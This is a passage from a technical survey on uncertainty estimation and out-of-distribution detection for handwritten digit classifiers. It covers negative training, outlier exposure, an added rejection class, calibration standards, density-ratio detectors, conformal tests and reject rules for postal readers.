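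Both Bayesian scores on MNIST improved with each increase in training data, the opposite of what Li and colleagues saw. Li and colleagues kept the features fixed, so more data could only narrow the posterior. Raina and Schmah trained the whole network, so more data also improved its features and made it more certain about ordinary digits, which widened the gap in uncertainty between digits and other images. Their largest training set was less than a tenth of MNIST, and the narrowing of the posterior might matter more with all 60,000 digits.

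## Training the classifier on images that are not digits

Nearly all the networks described so far were trained only on digits, and researchers then used what the networks had learned to look for signs that an input was unfamiliar. A more direct approach is to add other images to the training set and teach the network not to label them as digits. Hein and colleagues did this with noise in 2018, but engineers building machines to read handwriting had tried it decades earlier.

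### Rubbish in the post and at the bank

A machine that reads postcodes or cheques can decline to read an item and leave it to a person. This takes some labour, but a misread digit can send a letter to the wrong town or make a bank pay out the wrong amount. Wang's *Two Novel Learning-Based Criteria and Methods Based on Multiple Classifiers* points out that even a small percentage of errors could cause a huge loss in cheque reading. In the late 1980s, *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, described a reader that rejected a small percentage of digits from real US mail and made very few errors on the rest.

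Some of the images that such a machine should reject aren't digits. The machine must cut the handwriting in a zip code into separate characters, a step called segmentation, before a network can classify them. If it cuts in the wrong place, the network may receive half of a 4, or a 1 joined to part of a 7. *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* reports a network that misread 4% of hand-printed digits when it rejected none, compared with 3.4% for a human judge. Because the gap was so small, further improvement seemed to require more accurate segmentation.

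High confidence on fragments is more harmful if the machine uses confidence to decide where to cut. Suppose the strokes of a wide 4 barely touch, and the network labels the whole character a 4 with 90% confidence. If the machine cuts it in two, the network might label the left part a 6 with 96% confidence and the right part a 1 with 97%. The product is 93%, so the machine would choose the wrong cut. If the network had learned to give the left part no more than 30% for any digit, the product would be at most 29%, and the machine would choose the correct reading. Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, found it somewhat surprising that a very good reader of single characters is not, in general, a good basis for reading several at once. Misplaced confidence in fragments is one likely reason.

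Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, trained a digit reader on rubbish images as well as digits so that it would reject badly segmented characters. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, calls this method negative training and traces it to work by Linden and Kindermann in 1989. The designer can either add an output for rubbish images or train all the digit outputs to be low on them. All ten outputs can be low if each digit has its own sigmoid, because the outputs then don't have to sum to one.

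### Random patterns and handwritten letters

Vasconcelos tested negative training on handwritten characters from British mail. The networks had one hidden layer of 80 units and learned from 1,000 digits. In negative training, they also learned from random black-and-white patterns. Vasconcelos then tested the networks on 2,000 other digits and 7,800 letters, 300 of each letter. A network accepted an image only if its highest output exceeded all the others by a set margin. The table gives percentages.

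| Margin | Ordinary: digits read correctly | Ordinary: letters rejected | Negative training: digits read correctly | Negative training: letters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89.4 | 17 | 87.2 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 88.2 | 25 | 86.2 | 36 |
| 0.35 | 84.4 | 32 | 80.3 | 48 |
| 0.45 | 80.8 | 46 | 79.4 | 56 |
| 0.55 | 81.3 | 48 | 80.2 | 53 |
| 0.65 | 72.9 | 64 | 78.4 | 60 |

At margins up to 0.55, negative training raised the share of letters rejected by 5 to 16 percentage points. It also lowered the share of digits classified correctly, so part of the gain came from rejecting more images of every kind. Among networks that classified about 80% of the digits correctly, the ordinary ones rejected 46% or 48% of the letters, and those with negative training rejected 48% to 56%.

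Even these differences are uncertain. With negative training, the share of rejected letters fell from 56% to 53% when the margin rose from 0.45 to 0.55. A stricter margin can't make the same network reject fewer letters, so the rows must come from separately trained networks, and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Letters that look like digits explain only part of the poor result. At a margin of 0.25, an ordinary network accepted about 5,850 letters. In 919 of these cases, it read O as 0, I as 1, S as 5 or Z as 2.

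Vasconcelos argues that the method depends on how well the random patterns represent the images the network should reject. In a two-dimensional illustration, points placed all around the training classes led the network to draw closed boundaries around those classes. Images of random pixels don't surround handwritten digits in this way. They look like static, whereas letters, like digits, are strokes on an empty background. A network can separate digits from static perfectly and still classify letters as digits.

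### A detector trained on distorted digits

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a separate detector, using distorted digits as the abnormal examples. They first trained an MNIST classifier on ordinary digits only, together with a decoder, a set of layers that reconstructs the image from the classifier's internal values. They then froze both and added an "abnormality module", more layers that output a score for how normal the image is. The module uses the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. It learned to distinguish ordinary training digits from copies that the researchers had blurred, rotated or covered with Gaussian noise.

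The module's AUROC rounded to 100% on Omniglot, notMNIST, grey photographs and both kinds of noise. Using the same network's confidence instead gave an average AUROC of 93%. Training on distorted digits, unlike training on Vasconcelos's static, therefore prepared the detector for characters that were not in its training data.

An experiment on speech also showed good transfer. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a module on recordings with artificial noise, then tested it on Chinese speech and on recordings with real background noise from places such as airports and trains. The average AUROC was 97%, against 80% for confidence. The background noise barely affected the speech classifier, whose error rose only from 29.69% to 30.43%, so its confidence was a poor signal of the noise. A module that examines the input itself can detect changes that hardly change the classifier's predictions.

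The perfect scores on MNIST may be partly due to differences in size and stroke width between the image sets, which a detector based on reconstruction could pick up. Handwritten letters in MNIST's format would have been a harder test, but EMNIST, which contains such letters, was not released until 2017. The module also learned to treat rotated digits as abnormal, so in a mail sorter it might reject tilted 3s that the classifier classifies correctly.

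### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a general form of training on unfamiliar data. For a classifier, the method adds a term to the loss that rewards an even spread of probability on a sample of outliers. With ten digits, the loss is

average over digits of [−ln p_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(ln p₀(x′) + … + ln p₉(x′)) / 10]

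where y is the correct label of digit x, x′ is an outlier, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The outlier term is smallest, at ln 10 or 2.30, when every digit has a probability of 10%. If a letter gets 98% for the 4 and the other nine digits share the rest equally, the term is 5.50. Its derivative with respect to each logit is λ(pₖ − 0.1), so training lowers the logit for the 4 and raises the others until all ten are equal.

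The training outliers must be different from the test outliers, because a designer often can't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive. Hendrycks and colleagues report that what the network learns from the training outliers carries over to other distributions. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues covered text and both small and large image collections. It also mentions the practical drawback that someone has to scrape, curate or download the outliers.

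For a flexible enough network with unlimited data, minimising this loss gives a simple result. If a(x) is the density of digits at image x, b(x) is the density of outliers there, and P(k | x) is the probability that a digit with this appearance has label k, the best prediction is

pₖ(x) = [a(x) P(k | x) + λ b(x) / 10] / [a(x) + λ b(x)]

If the outliers include handwritten letters, a clear K has a digit density a(x) close to zero and an outlier density b(x) well above zero, so every digit gets about 10%. A single vertical stroke might be as common among the outliers, as a lowercase L, as among the digits. With λ = 0.5, the best prediction for the stroke is then 70% for the 1, so the classifier also becomes less confident about genuine 1s. If an image resembles neither the digits nor the outliers, both densities are close to zero. The loss then barely constrains the prediction, which depends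 on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### Flat distributions and generated outliers

A classifier trained with outlier exposure responds to ambiguous digits and unfamiliar images in the same way, by spreading the probability over several digits. Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, are designed to distinguish the two. Like an evidential network, a Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. During training, its target for an ordinary digit is a narrow distribution around the correct label. For an outlier, the target is a flat distribution, in which every set of class probabilities is equally likely.

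With only two classes, 4 and 9, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (50, 50) suits a digit halfway between them, and a flat one, with parameters (1, 1), suits an outlier. Both have an average prediction of 50% for each class and a predictive entropy of 0.693. Mutual information can be used to distinguish them, because it is about 0.005 for the ambiguous digit and 0.193 for the outlier.

The loss for a Prior Network includes a term for outliers, which the evidential loss lacks, but this term covers only the outliers in the training set. A network trained to give a flat distribution for photographs of dogs won't necessarily give one for the letter K.

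In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed generating the outliers instead of collecting them. One network learns to produce images close to the edge of the training classes, and the classifier learns to be uncertain about these images. They are closer to the digits than random pixels are, so letters are less likely to go undetected. However, a digit image can change in 784 independent directions, and the classifier can remain confident in any direction where the generator produces no outliers.

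### An eleventh answer

The simplest remedy is to give the network an eleventh output for "none of these" and use it as the label for every outlier during training. The network can then assign about 50% each to 4 and 9 for a digit that resembles both, and assign most of the probability to the eleventh class for a K. This shows the user whether the network is uncertain about which digit the image shows or about whether it shows a digit at all.

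Vernekar and colleagues argued in 2019 that adding a "none of these" class can work far from the training data, where training the network to give equal probabilities on outliers fails. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches one in almost every direction as the input is scaled up. If the network has only digit classes, it must assign that confidence to a digit. Training can make the ten logits equal on the outliers, but small differences in slope will still make them diverge further out. With the added class, the network can assign high confidence to "none of these" instead.

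In a one-dimensional example, 4s lie near x = −1 and 9s near x = 1. The logits are −3x for the 4, 3x for the 9 and 8|x| − 10 for the added class, and ReLUs can compute |x| exactly as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The 9 gets 99% of the probability at x = 1, but the added class gets 99% at x = 3 and even more as x grows. In a digit classifier, the added class's logit would have to grow fastest in every direction, and training encourages this only where the training data include outliers.

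This advantage matters little for letters, because their pixels have the same range of values as those of digits. Nguyen and colleagues found with their evolved images that adding a class does not protect against deliberate attack either.

The probability the network assigns to the added class also depends on how common outliers were during training. Suppose half of the training images were outliers, and a well-calibrated network gives an image a 90% probability of being one. If only one image in a hundred is an outlier in actual use, and the images of each kind are otherwise similar to those in training, the correct probability is about 8%. A designer needs to know the new share of outliers to make this correction, and without it the classifier may reject far too many digits.

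### Outliers unlike those seen in training

The main question about all these methods is how well they work on kinds of outlier that weren't in the training set. In Hein and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, training on blurred noise lowered confidence far more on grey photographs than on handwritten letters.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. They trained one ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and another with photographs from another set, TIN-597, as outliers. Each training batch had 128 familiar images and 256 outliers. They set λ to 0.5 and averaged the results over three runs. The test outliers came from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, and photographs of house numbers, textures and places.

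Outlier exposure improved detection on most of these sets but not on MNIST. Li and colleagues think this is because digits differ so much from natural photographs. If they are right, an image that is very different from the familiar classes isn't necessarily easy to detect after this training. Similarity to the training outliers seems to matter more. That would also fit the results of Hein and colleagues, since blurred noise fills the frame with shades of grey, as photographs do, while letters leave most of it black.

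The network with outlier exposure also became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. On photographs from other collections and on corrupted copies of the test images, accuracy fell by more than 10%. All of these images belonged to one of the ten classes. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to training the network to be uncertain about a large range of inputs. A blurred photograph of a cat, for example, may resemble the outliers more than it resembles the sharp photographs of cats in the training set. The network then gives all ten classes nearly equal probability, so a small error can make a wrong class the most probable.

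Digit classifiers would have a similar problem if they were trained with typeface letters as outliers. The network might learn that clean, printed strokes indicate an outlier and assign low confidence to printed digits, which it could otherwise have classified correctly.

Li and colleagues tested an added class in a much smaller setting. They trained a ResNet-18 on two classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class. When tested on the remaining 96 classes, the network classified bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice. They conclude that an added class works only when the test outliers are very similar to the training outliers.

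They measured similarity with BERT, a language model, which compares the class names rather than the images, so it is a rough guide to how the images look. It may place "mouse" close to "keyboard" because of computer mice, although the photographs show animals. The measure works better for hamsters, which do look more like porcupines than like cups. The test is also severe, because two outlier classes can't represent the other 96. A larger and more varied set of outliers would probably transfer better, as the outlier exposure results suggest.

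Hendrycks and Gimpel's module transferred much better than either of these networks, detecting letters and photographs after training on distorted digits. But it also used the reconstruction, and it didn't have to classify anything. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test whether it would do as well on EMNIST letters.

### When the rubbish is predictable

Li and colleagues consider adding a class for unfamiliar inputs the most natural way to correct an ordinary classifier. But they object that the examples in this class must share some structure and represent the inputs the network will receive in use, a requirement they call unrealistic in many cases. Their example is autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar object is different each time.

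The designer of a postal reader can predict most of the fragments, because the machine's own segmentation produces them. If the designer has lines of handwriting with the correct cuts marked, cutting them elsewhere produces as many fragments as needed, from the same writers and the same scanner. Workers can also collect and label stray letters, bars and smudges from ordinary mail. The training outliers are then close to the ones the machine will receive, so transfer to very different outliers matters less.

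Some of these fragments would do harm as training examples because they look like real digits. Half of a 4 may be a single vertical stroke, like a 1, and the lower half of an 8 often looks like a 0. Labelling many such images as rubbish teaches the network to reject real 1s and 0s, as in the earlier example of the lowercase L. The designer can leave these fragments out and use the surrounding characters to detect the wrong cut.

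A classifier trained on non-digit images will still receive some that are unlike any in its training set. Vasconcelos recounts a test proposed by Smieja and Mühlenbein, in which someone leaves a pen tablet for entering digits unattended and a dog puts its paw on it. The training set is unlikely to include paw prints. Operators can add such images later, but only if the classifier rejected them or someone noticed the mistake. If the classifier confidently labels an image as a digit, it may go unchecked.

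## What a correct uncertainty estimate would be on an unfamiliar character

If half of the people who write a shape between a 4 and a 9 mean a 4 and half mean a 9, the network should give each digit 50%, and enough handwriting samples could confirm that figure. Nobody can check the ten probabilities the network gives a handwritten K in this way. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the true label probabilities exist only where the training distribution produces inputs, and a collection of digits contains no Ks.

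The problem is visible in the formula for the true probability of digit k, given an image x that shows a digit:

P(k | x) = πₖ p(x | k) / (π₀ p(x | 0) + … + π₉ p(x | 9))

Here πₖ is the share of digit k among all digits, and p(x | k) is the density of the image among drawings of that digit. If nobody ever writes a digit that looks like the K, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

The densities may be tiny instead of zero. Suppose one 4 in a trillion looks exactly like the K, and so does one 9 in a thousand trillion. If 4s and 9s are equally common and no other digit ever takes this shape, a digit that looks like the K has a 99.9% probability of being a 4. A network that gives the K a 99.9% probability of being a 4 would then be correct, assuming the K is a digit. But the user of a postal reader also needs to know whether it is a digit. And no realistic training set would be large enough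 to measure frequencies this small.

D'Angelo and Henning add that OOD inputs have no universal mathematical definition, and that nobody can derive guarantees for a detector without one. Researchers have instead used several standards of correctness, which can conflict.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

All ten answers are wrong for a letter, so the confidence that matches a network's accuracy on letters is 0%. A softmax over ten digits can't give a confidence that low, because its largest probability is always at least 10%. Even a network that gave every digit 10% would be overconfident by 10 percentage points on letters.

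Most users receive a mixture of digits and letters, and the right confidence then depends on the mixture. Suppose a network accepts every digit, reads 99% of them correctly and also accepts 30% of letters. If letters make up a share s of the stream, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.99 × (1 − s) / (1 − s + 0.3 × s)

| Letters in the stream | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
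| None | 99.0% |
| 1% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 95.8% |
| 50% | 76.2% |
| 76% | 50.8% |

The last row has the same share of unfamiliar characters as Wang and colleagues' mixture of digits and Omniglot characters. The correct average confidence falls from 99% to 51%, even though the network and its training data are the same in every row. Training digits contain no information about s, so a method that learns only from them can't be calibrated on every stream.

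Calibration also describes groups of predictions, not single ones. If 10% of the input images are letters, a network that gave every accepted image a confidence of 95.8% would be perfectly calibrated, even though it would be wrong about every accepted letter.

### An eleventh probability

A network with an additional output for "none of these" can assign probability to a character belonging to none of the ten digit classes, which a ten-way softmax can't do. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) define calibration over the known classes plus this extra one, on a stream that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Unlike outlier exposure, their method uses no unfamiliar images before deployment.

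A common practice, here called reject-or-classify, is to compute a separate unfamiliarity score for each image and reject images that score above a threshold. The threshold is often set to reject the most unusual 5% of familiar images. The extra class for unfamiliar images gets a probability of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. If this rule ever accepts a letter or rejects a digit, its average log loss is infinite, because it has given the correct answer a probability of zero. A 5% threshold rejects some digits by design, so it makes the loss infinite.

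Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz turn the score into an extra logit instead. For digits, their method would relabel the 5% of held-out digits with the highest scores as "none of these". It would then fit a nonlinear function from the score to the eleventh logit, so that the eleven probabilities predict the new labels as well as possible.

The table gives the results of testing the method on ImageNet, in percent, with the unfamiliarity score based on the largest logit. The last three sets contain only unfamiliar photographs, so an error there means the network chose one of the 1,000 known classes.

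| Photographs | Error, threshold | Error, extra logit | Calibration error, threshold | Calibration error, extra logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test | 25.2 | 25.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 51.8 | 48.3 | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| NINCO (near) | 77.2 | 75.0 | 40.3 | 37.0 |
| SSB-Hard (near) | 84.8 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 49.4 |

The extra logit improved calibration on all four sets, but the calibration error on SSB-Hard was still 49%. This is unsurprising, because the method learns the extra class from unusual images of familiar classes, and it may learn little about what a K looks like from a badly smudged 5. The designer also chooses the 5% share, so the extra probability will probably be too low on a stream where most images are letters.

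If the designer knew how common letters were and what they looked like, Bayes' rule would give the exact probability. Let r be the density of an image among letters divided by its density among digits. Then

P(letter | x) = s × r / (1 − s + s × r)

A K with r = 1,000 has a 99.1% probability of being a letter if letters make up 10% of the stream, but only 50% if they make up 0.1%. A plain vertical stroke might be half as common among letters as among digits, so r = 0.5. Its probability of being a letter is then 5.3% if letters make up 10% of the stream and 61% if they make up 76%.

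### Ten percent for every digit

Many digit experiments use a simpler standard. Kristiadi and colleagues, like Louizos and Welling, hold that an ideal model would assign each digit a probability of 10% for every notMNIST letter.

The Brier score offers one justification. If "none of these" is the correct answer and the network has no output for it, the score on a letter is

1 + p₀² + p₁² + … + p₉²

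If "not a digit" counts as an eleventh outcome, which the network always gives zero probability, the Brier score for a letter is 1.1 when the network gives every digit 10% and 2 when it gives one digit all the probability. Lower scores are better, so equal probabilities are the best a ten-way network can do on an image that is certainly a letter.

For an image that might be a digit, minimising the expected Brier score gives a mixture like the one for outlier exposure:

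pₖ = (1 − t) × P(k | x) + t / 10

where t is the probability that the image is a letter. A vertical stroke could be an I or a 1. Suppose that 99% of the digits with this shape are 1s. The best probability for the 1 is then 94% if letters are 10% of the stream, and 44% if they are 76%.

Equal probabilities are therefore the wrong standard for a letter I unless letters greatly outnumber digits. The ensemble that confidently labelled such letters as 1 may have given nearly the right answer for a stream with few letters, since its only input was the pixels, with no indication that the images came from notMNIST.

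Another justification is caution. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that outputs a set of plausible probability distributions, called a credal set. In the simplest version of the paper's decision rule, the user chooses the prediction with the smallest worst-case expected loss over this set. With log loss, this prediction is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy.

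The set widens where the training data offer little evidence. Löhr and colleagues calculate the evidence, e, by adding up every training image's similarity to the new one. If all the evidence favours the digit 1, the set contains every distribution that gives the 1 a probability of at least α^(1/e). The designer chooses α, and a smaller value admits less plausible distributions. With α = 0.1, the minimum probability is 98% for e = 100, 79% for e = 10 and 10% for e = 1. As the evidence decreases, the cautious prediction gives the 1 this minimum probability until it falls to 10%. With less evidence than that, all ten digits get equal probabilities.

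A stroke that resembles many training 1s would still get high confidence, while a shape unlike any training digit would get 10% for each digit. But the method compares images by the network's features, so a K with the features of a 4 would appear to have plenty of evidence for being a 4. The argument also assumes that one of the ten labels is correct and the user doesn't know which.

Caution can change the best prediction even when the true probabilities are known. The full rule concentrates on the largest losses. In an example by Löhr and colleagues, the true probabilities of two classes are 80% and 20%, and only the part of the log loss above 0.5 counts. The best prediction is then 61% and 39%, which is less confident than a calibrated one.

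### Correct relative to a prior

By the Bayesian standard, a prediction is correct if it follows from the prior and the training data by Bayes' rule. This standard doesn't need a true label for the K, so it avoids the problem of zero divided by zero. However, the choice of prior is subjective, as D'Angelo and Henning note, so two designers with different priors could make different predictions for the K and both be correct. Their example with two hypotheses also showed that a correct Bayesian prediction can be confident everywhere.

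A ten-class model also assigns zero prior probability to an image not being a digit, so by Bayes' rule the posterior probability is zero too, whatever the image looks like. To represent doubt about whether a K is a digit, the model must include letters, with a prior share s and a density for their appearance. The formula for P(letter | x) then gives the Bayesian answer, but s and the letter density come from the designer's beliefs, not from the digits.

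This standard is still useful for checking a computation. If an approximate method assigns the K to a digit with 99% probability and the exact posterior gives 60%, the approximation is wrong. If the exact posterior also gives 99%, a user who wants lower confidence has to change the model or the prior.

### The ratio of two densities

If the only aim is to separate letters from digits, there is a best possible score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, obtain it from a lemma that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. The score is the ratio r used above:

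r(x) = density of x among OOD inputs / density of x among in-distribution inputs

No other score detects a larger share of the OOD inputs at any given false alarm rate, so this score also has the highest possible AUROC.

The proof is short. Let detector A flag every image with r above a threshold c, and let detector B be any other detector with no more false alarms. Compare the images that only one of them flags. In the part that only A flags, the share of letters is at least c times the share of digits, because r is above c there. In the part that only B flags, it is at most c times the share of digits. Subtracting one from the other gives

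letters flagged by A − letters flagged by B ≥ c × (digits flagged by A − digits flagged by B)

where each term is a share of all letters or all digits. If A has the largest false-alarm rate allowed, the right-hand side is at least zero, so A detects at least as many letters as B.

To identify a letter, a detector needs to know how common a shape is among letters as well as among digits. Suppose a 7 with a bar through the stem, as some people write it, has a shape that makes up 0.01% of digits and 0.01% of letters, while K-like shapes make up 0.1% of digits, as careless 4s, and 4% of letters. A detector that uses only the density of digits would flag the barred 7 first, because it is rarer. The best detector uses the ratio of a shape's frequency among letters to its frequency among digits. This ratio is 1 for the barred 7 and 40 for the K, so the best detector flags the K first.

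The ratio also solves the earlier problem of how a computer records an image. If the computer stores the square of each pixel's brightness, both densities for a given image change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Paplhám and colleagues stress that the ratio doesn't depend on the labels or on the loss for misclassifying an image. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that doubt about the label is different from doubt about where an image came from. But the ratio's numerator depends on the unfamiliar inputs, so the best detector changes if the scanner picks up photographs of shoes instead of letters. A training set of digits provides information only about the denominator.

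Even the exact ratio can't separate images that look the same. Suppose 10% of letters are indistinguishable from ordinary digits and occur with the same relative frequencies as those digits, while the rest look like no digit. The best possible AUROC is then 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

### Guarantees from digits alone

Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, a detector that learns only from familiar data generally cannot approach the best possible performance, even as the data grow.

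For example, suppose vertical strokes make up 10% of the digits. In one post office, 90% of the stray letters are vertical strokes, so r = 9. In another, none are, so r = 0. A good detector should flag strokes before other digit shapes in the first office and accept them in the second. But both offices have the same training digits, so a given training method produces the same detector for both.

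Fang and colleagues also identified cases in which learning is possible. In one, the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the detector is flexible enough to represent every way of classifying them. Given unlimited digits to train on, the detector could memorise every image that ever occurs as a digit and flag the rest. MNIST images are finite in number, but 784 pixels with 256 shades each allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, so this is of no practical use.

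Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz similarly suggest that uncertainty estimation may be impossible without strong assumptions about which differences between images matter.

Digits alone can still support a weaker guarantee. Bates and colleagues studied conformal tests for outliers in 2023. These tests compare a new image's unfamiliarity score with the scores of n digits that the network didn't train on, called the calibration digits:

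p-value = (1 + number of calibration digits with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose 29 of 999 calibration digits score at least as high as the new image. The p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03, so a test at the 5% level flags the image. If the new image is a digit from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. The test therefore flags such digits at most 5% of the time, on average over different sets of calibration digits.

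The limit on false alarms holds even when the score is poor. If the score is a random number, the test flags about 5% of digits and about 5% of letters. If the score is lower on every letter than on every digit, the test flags no letters. To estimate how many letters a test catches, the designer needs example letters. The limit can fail for digits from a different source, such as a new scanner.

### Error that better knowledge would remove

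Paplhám and colleagues propose judging epistemic uncertainty by regret, which is the expected loss of the network's prediction minus the expected loss of the best prediction someone could make if they knew the true label probabilities. On images that are equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, a network that gives each label 50% has no regret, although half of its answers will be wrong.

Regret depends on the loss. In one example, the true probability that an image shows a cat is 90%, but the network gives "cat" only 55%. The regret is 0.29 under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. It is zero if the loss only counts wrong labels, because the network still answers "cat".

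For a Bayesian network, mutual information is the expected regret under log loss, averaged over the posterior. Disagreement between sampled networks therefore estimates how much the prediction would improve if the user knew which network was right.

Measuring the actual regret requires the true label probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues approximated them with CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. They tested 14 methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, DDU and evidential networks. For each method, they rejected the photographs with the highest epistemic uncertainty first and measured the average regret on the rest at every acceptance rate.

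They then ranked the methods on this task and on several others. The table compares each ranking with the one for regret under log loss. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Ranking compared with the regret ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret, with a different random seed | 0.93 |
| Selective prediction (total loss on accepted photographs) | 0.96 |
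| Active learning (choosing images to label) | 0.18 |
| Near OOD detection | 0.18 |
| Far OOD detection | 0.04 |

How well a method detected unfamiliar photographs therefore barely predicted how well it identified avoidable errors on familiar ones. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the correlation between two seeds was high. But the result depends on the data and the loss. With the other two losses, the correlations with OOD detection on CIFAR-10H were between 0.22 and 0.53, and for estimating ages from faces they were 0.64 and 0.47.

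Even with perfect estimates, different tasks would need different uncertainty scores. Paplhám and colleagues also constructed a problem with one input value in which they could calculate every ideal score exactly. They used each score to select the 20% of inputs that mattered most for its task. The set for selective prediction overlapped little with the set for regret and hardly at all with the set for OOD detection. The inputs selected for selective prediction tended to come from noisy regions, those for regret from regions where the prediction was wrong, and those for OOD detection from regions with few training points.

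Hofman and colleagues similarly conclude that no single measure is best for every task. They found that mutual information was best for OOD detection, and that a measure of disagreement about the most probable label did best in active learning. For selective prediction, the measure should match the loss the user cares about.

Regret doesn't determine what a network should output for a K, because the ten labels may have no true probabilities for that input. Adding "none of these" as a label makes regret well defined, but on a clear letter every ten-way softmax then has infinite regret under log loss, and a regret of 1 under a loss that only counts wrong labels. Under either loss, a network that gives 10% to each digit has the same regret as one that gives 99% to the digit 4.

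### When to pass the image to a person

A postal reader needs a decision, and its designer can judge an uncertainty estimate by the cost of the decisions it leads to. Chow analysed this choice in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing the image to a person costs d. Answering has an expected cost equal to the probability of error, so the reader should reject the image when

probability of error > d

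Paplhám and colleagues note that the best rule is still a threshold on expected error if the designer sets the share of images to accept, or the largest tolerable error rate, instead of a penalty. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also cite Chow on choosing whether to reject or classify an image, but their rule uses only the unfamiliarity score, so it can accept an ordinary-looking digit that is impossible to read.

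On a mixed stream, an answer is right only if the image is a digit and the network chooses the correct one. The probability of error is therefore

1 − (1 − t) × P(chosen digit | x)

where t is again the probability that the image is a letter. The table uses invented values for four images, including the vertical stroke and the K from earlier.

| Image | r | P(chosen digit), if it is a digit | Error, 10% letters | Error, 76% letters |
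|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 0.001 | 99% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Vertical stroke | 0.5 | 99% | 6.2% | 61.7% |
| Scrawl between 4 and 9 | 0.5 | 50% | 52.6% | 80.6% |
| K | 1,000 | 98% | 99.1% | nearly 100% |

With d = 0.2 and 10% letters, the reader should accept the clear 4 and the vertical stroke and reject the scrawl and the K. A detector based on r alone can't separate the stroke from the scrawl, because they have the same r. The ten label probabilities alone can't separate the K from the clear 4, because they are almost the same for both. The decision requires r, the label probabilities and the share of letters. When that share rises to 76%, the reader should reject the stroke too.

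Some kinds of error may also be worse than others. If accepting a stray letter as a digit carries five times the loss of misreading a digit, the expected loss from accepting the stroke on the stream with 10% letters rises from 0.06 to 0.27. That is more than the loss of 0.2 from asking a person, so the reader should reject the stroke even though it is probably a 1.
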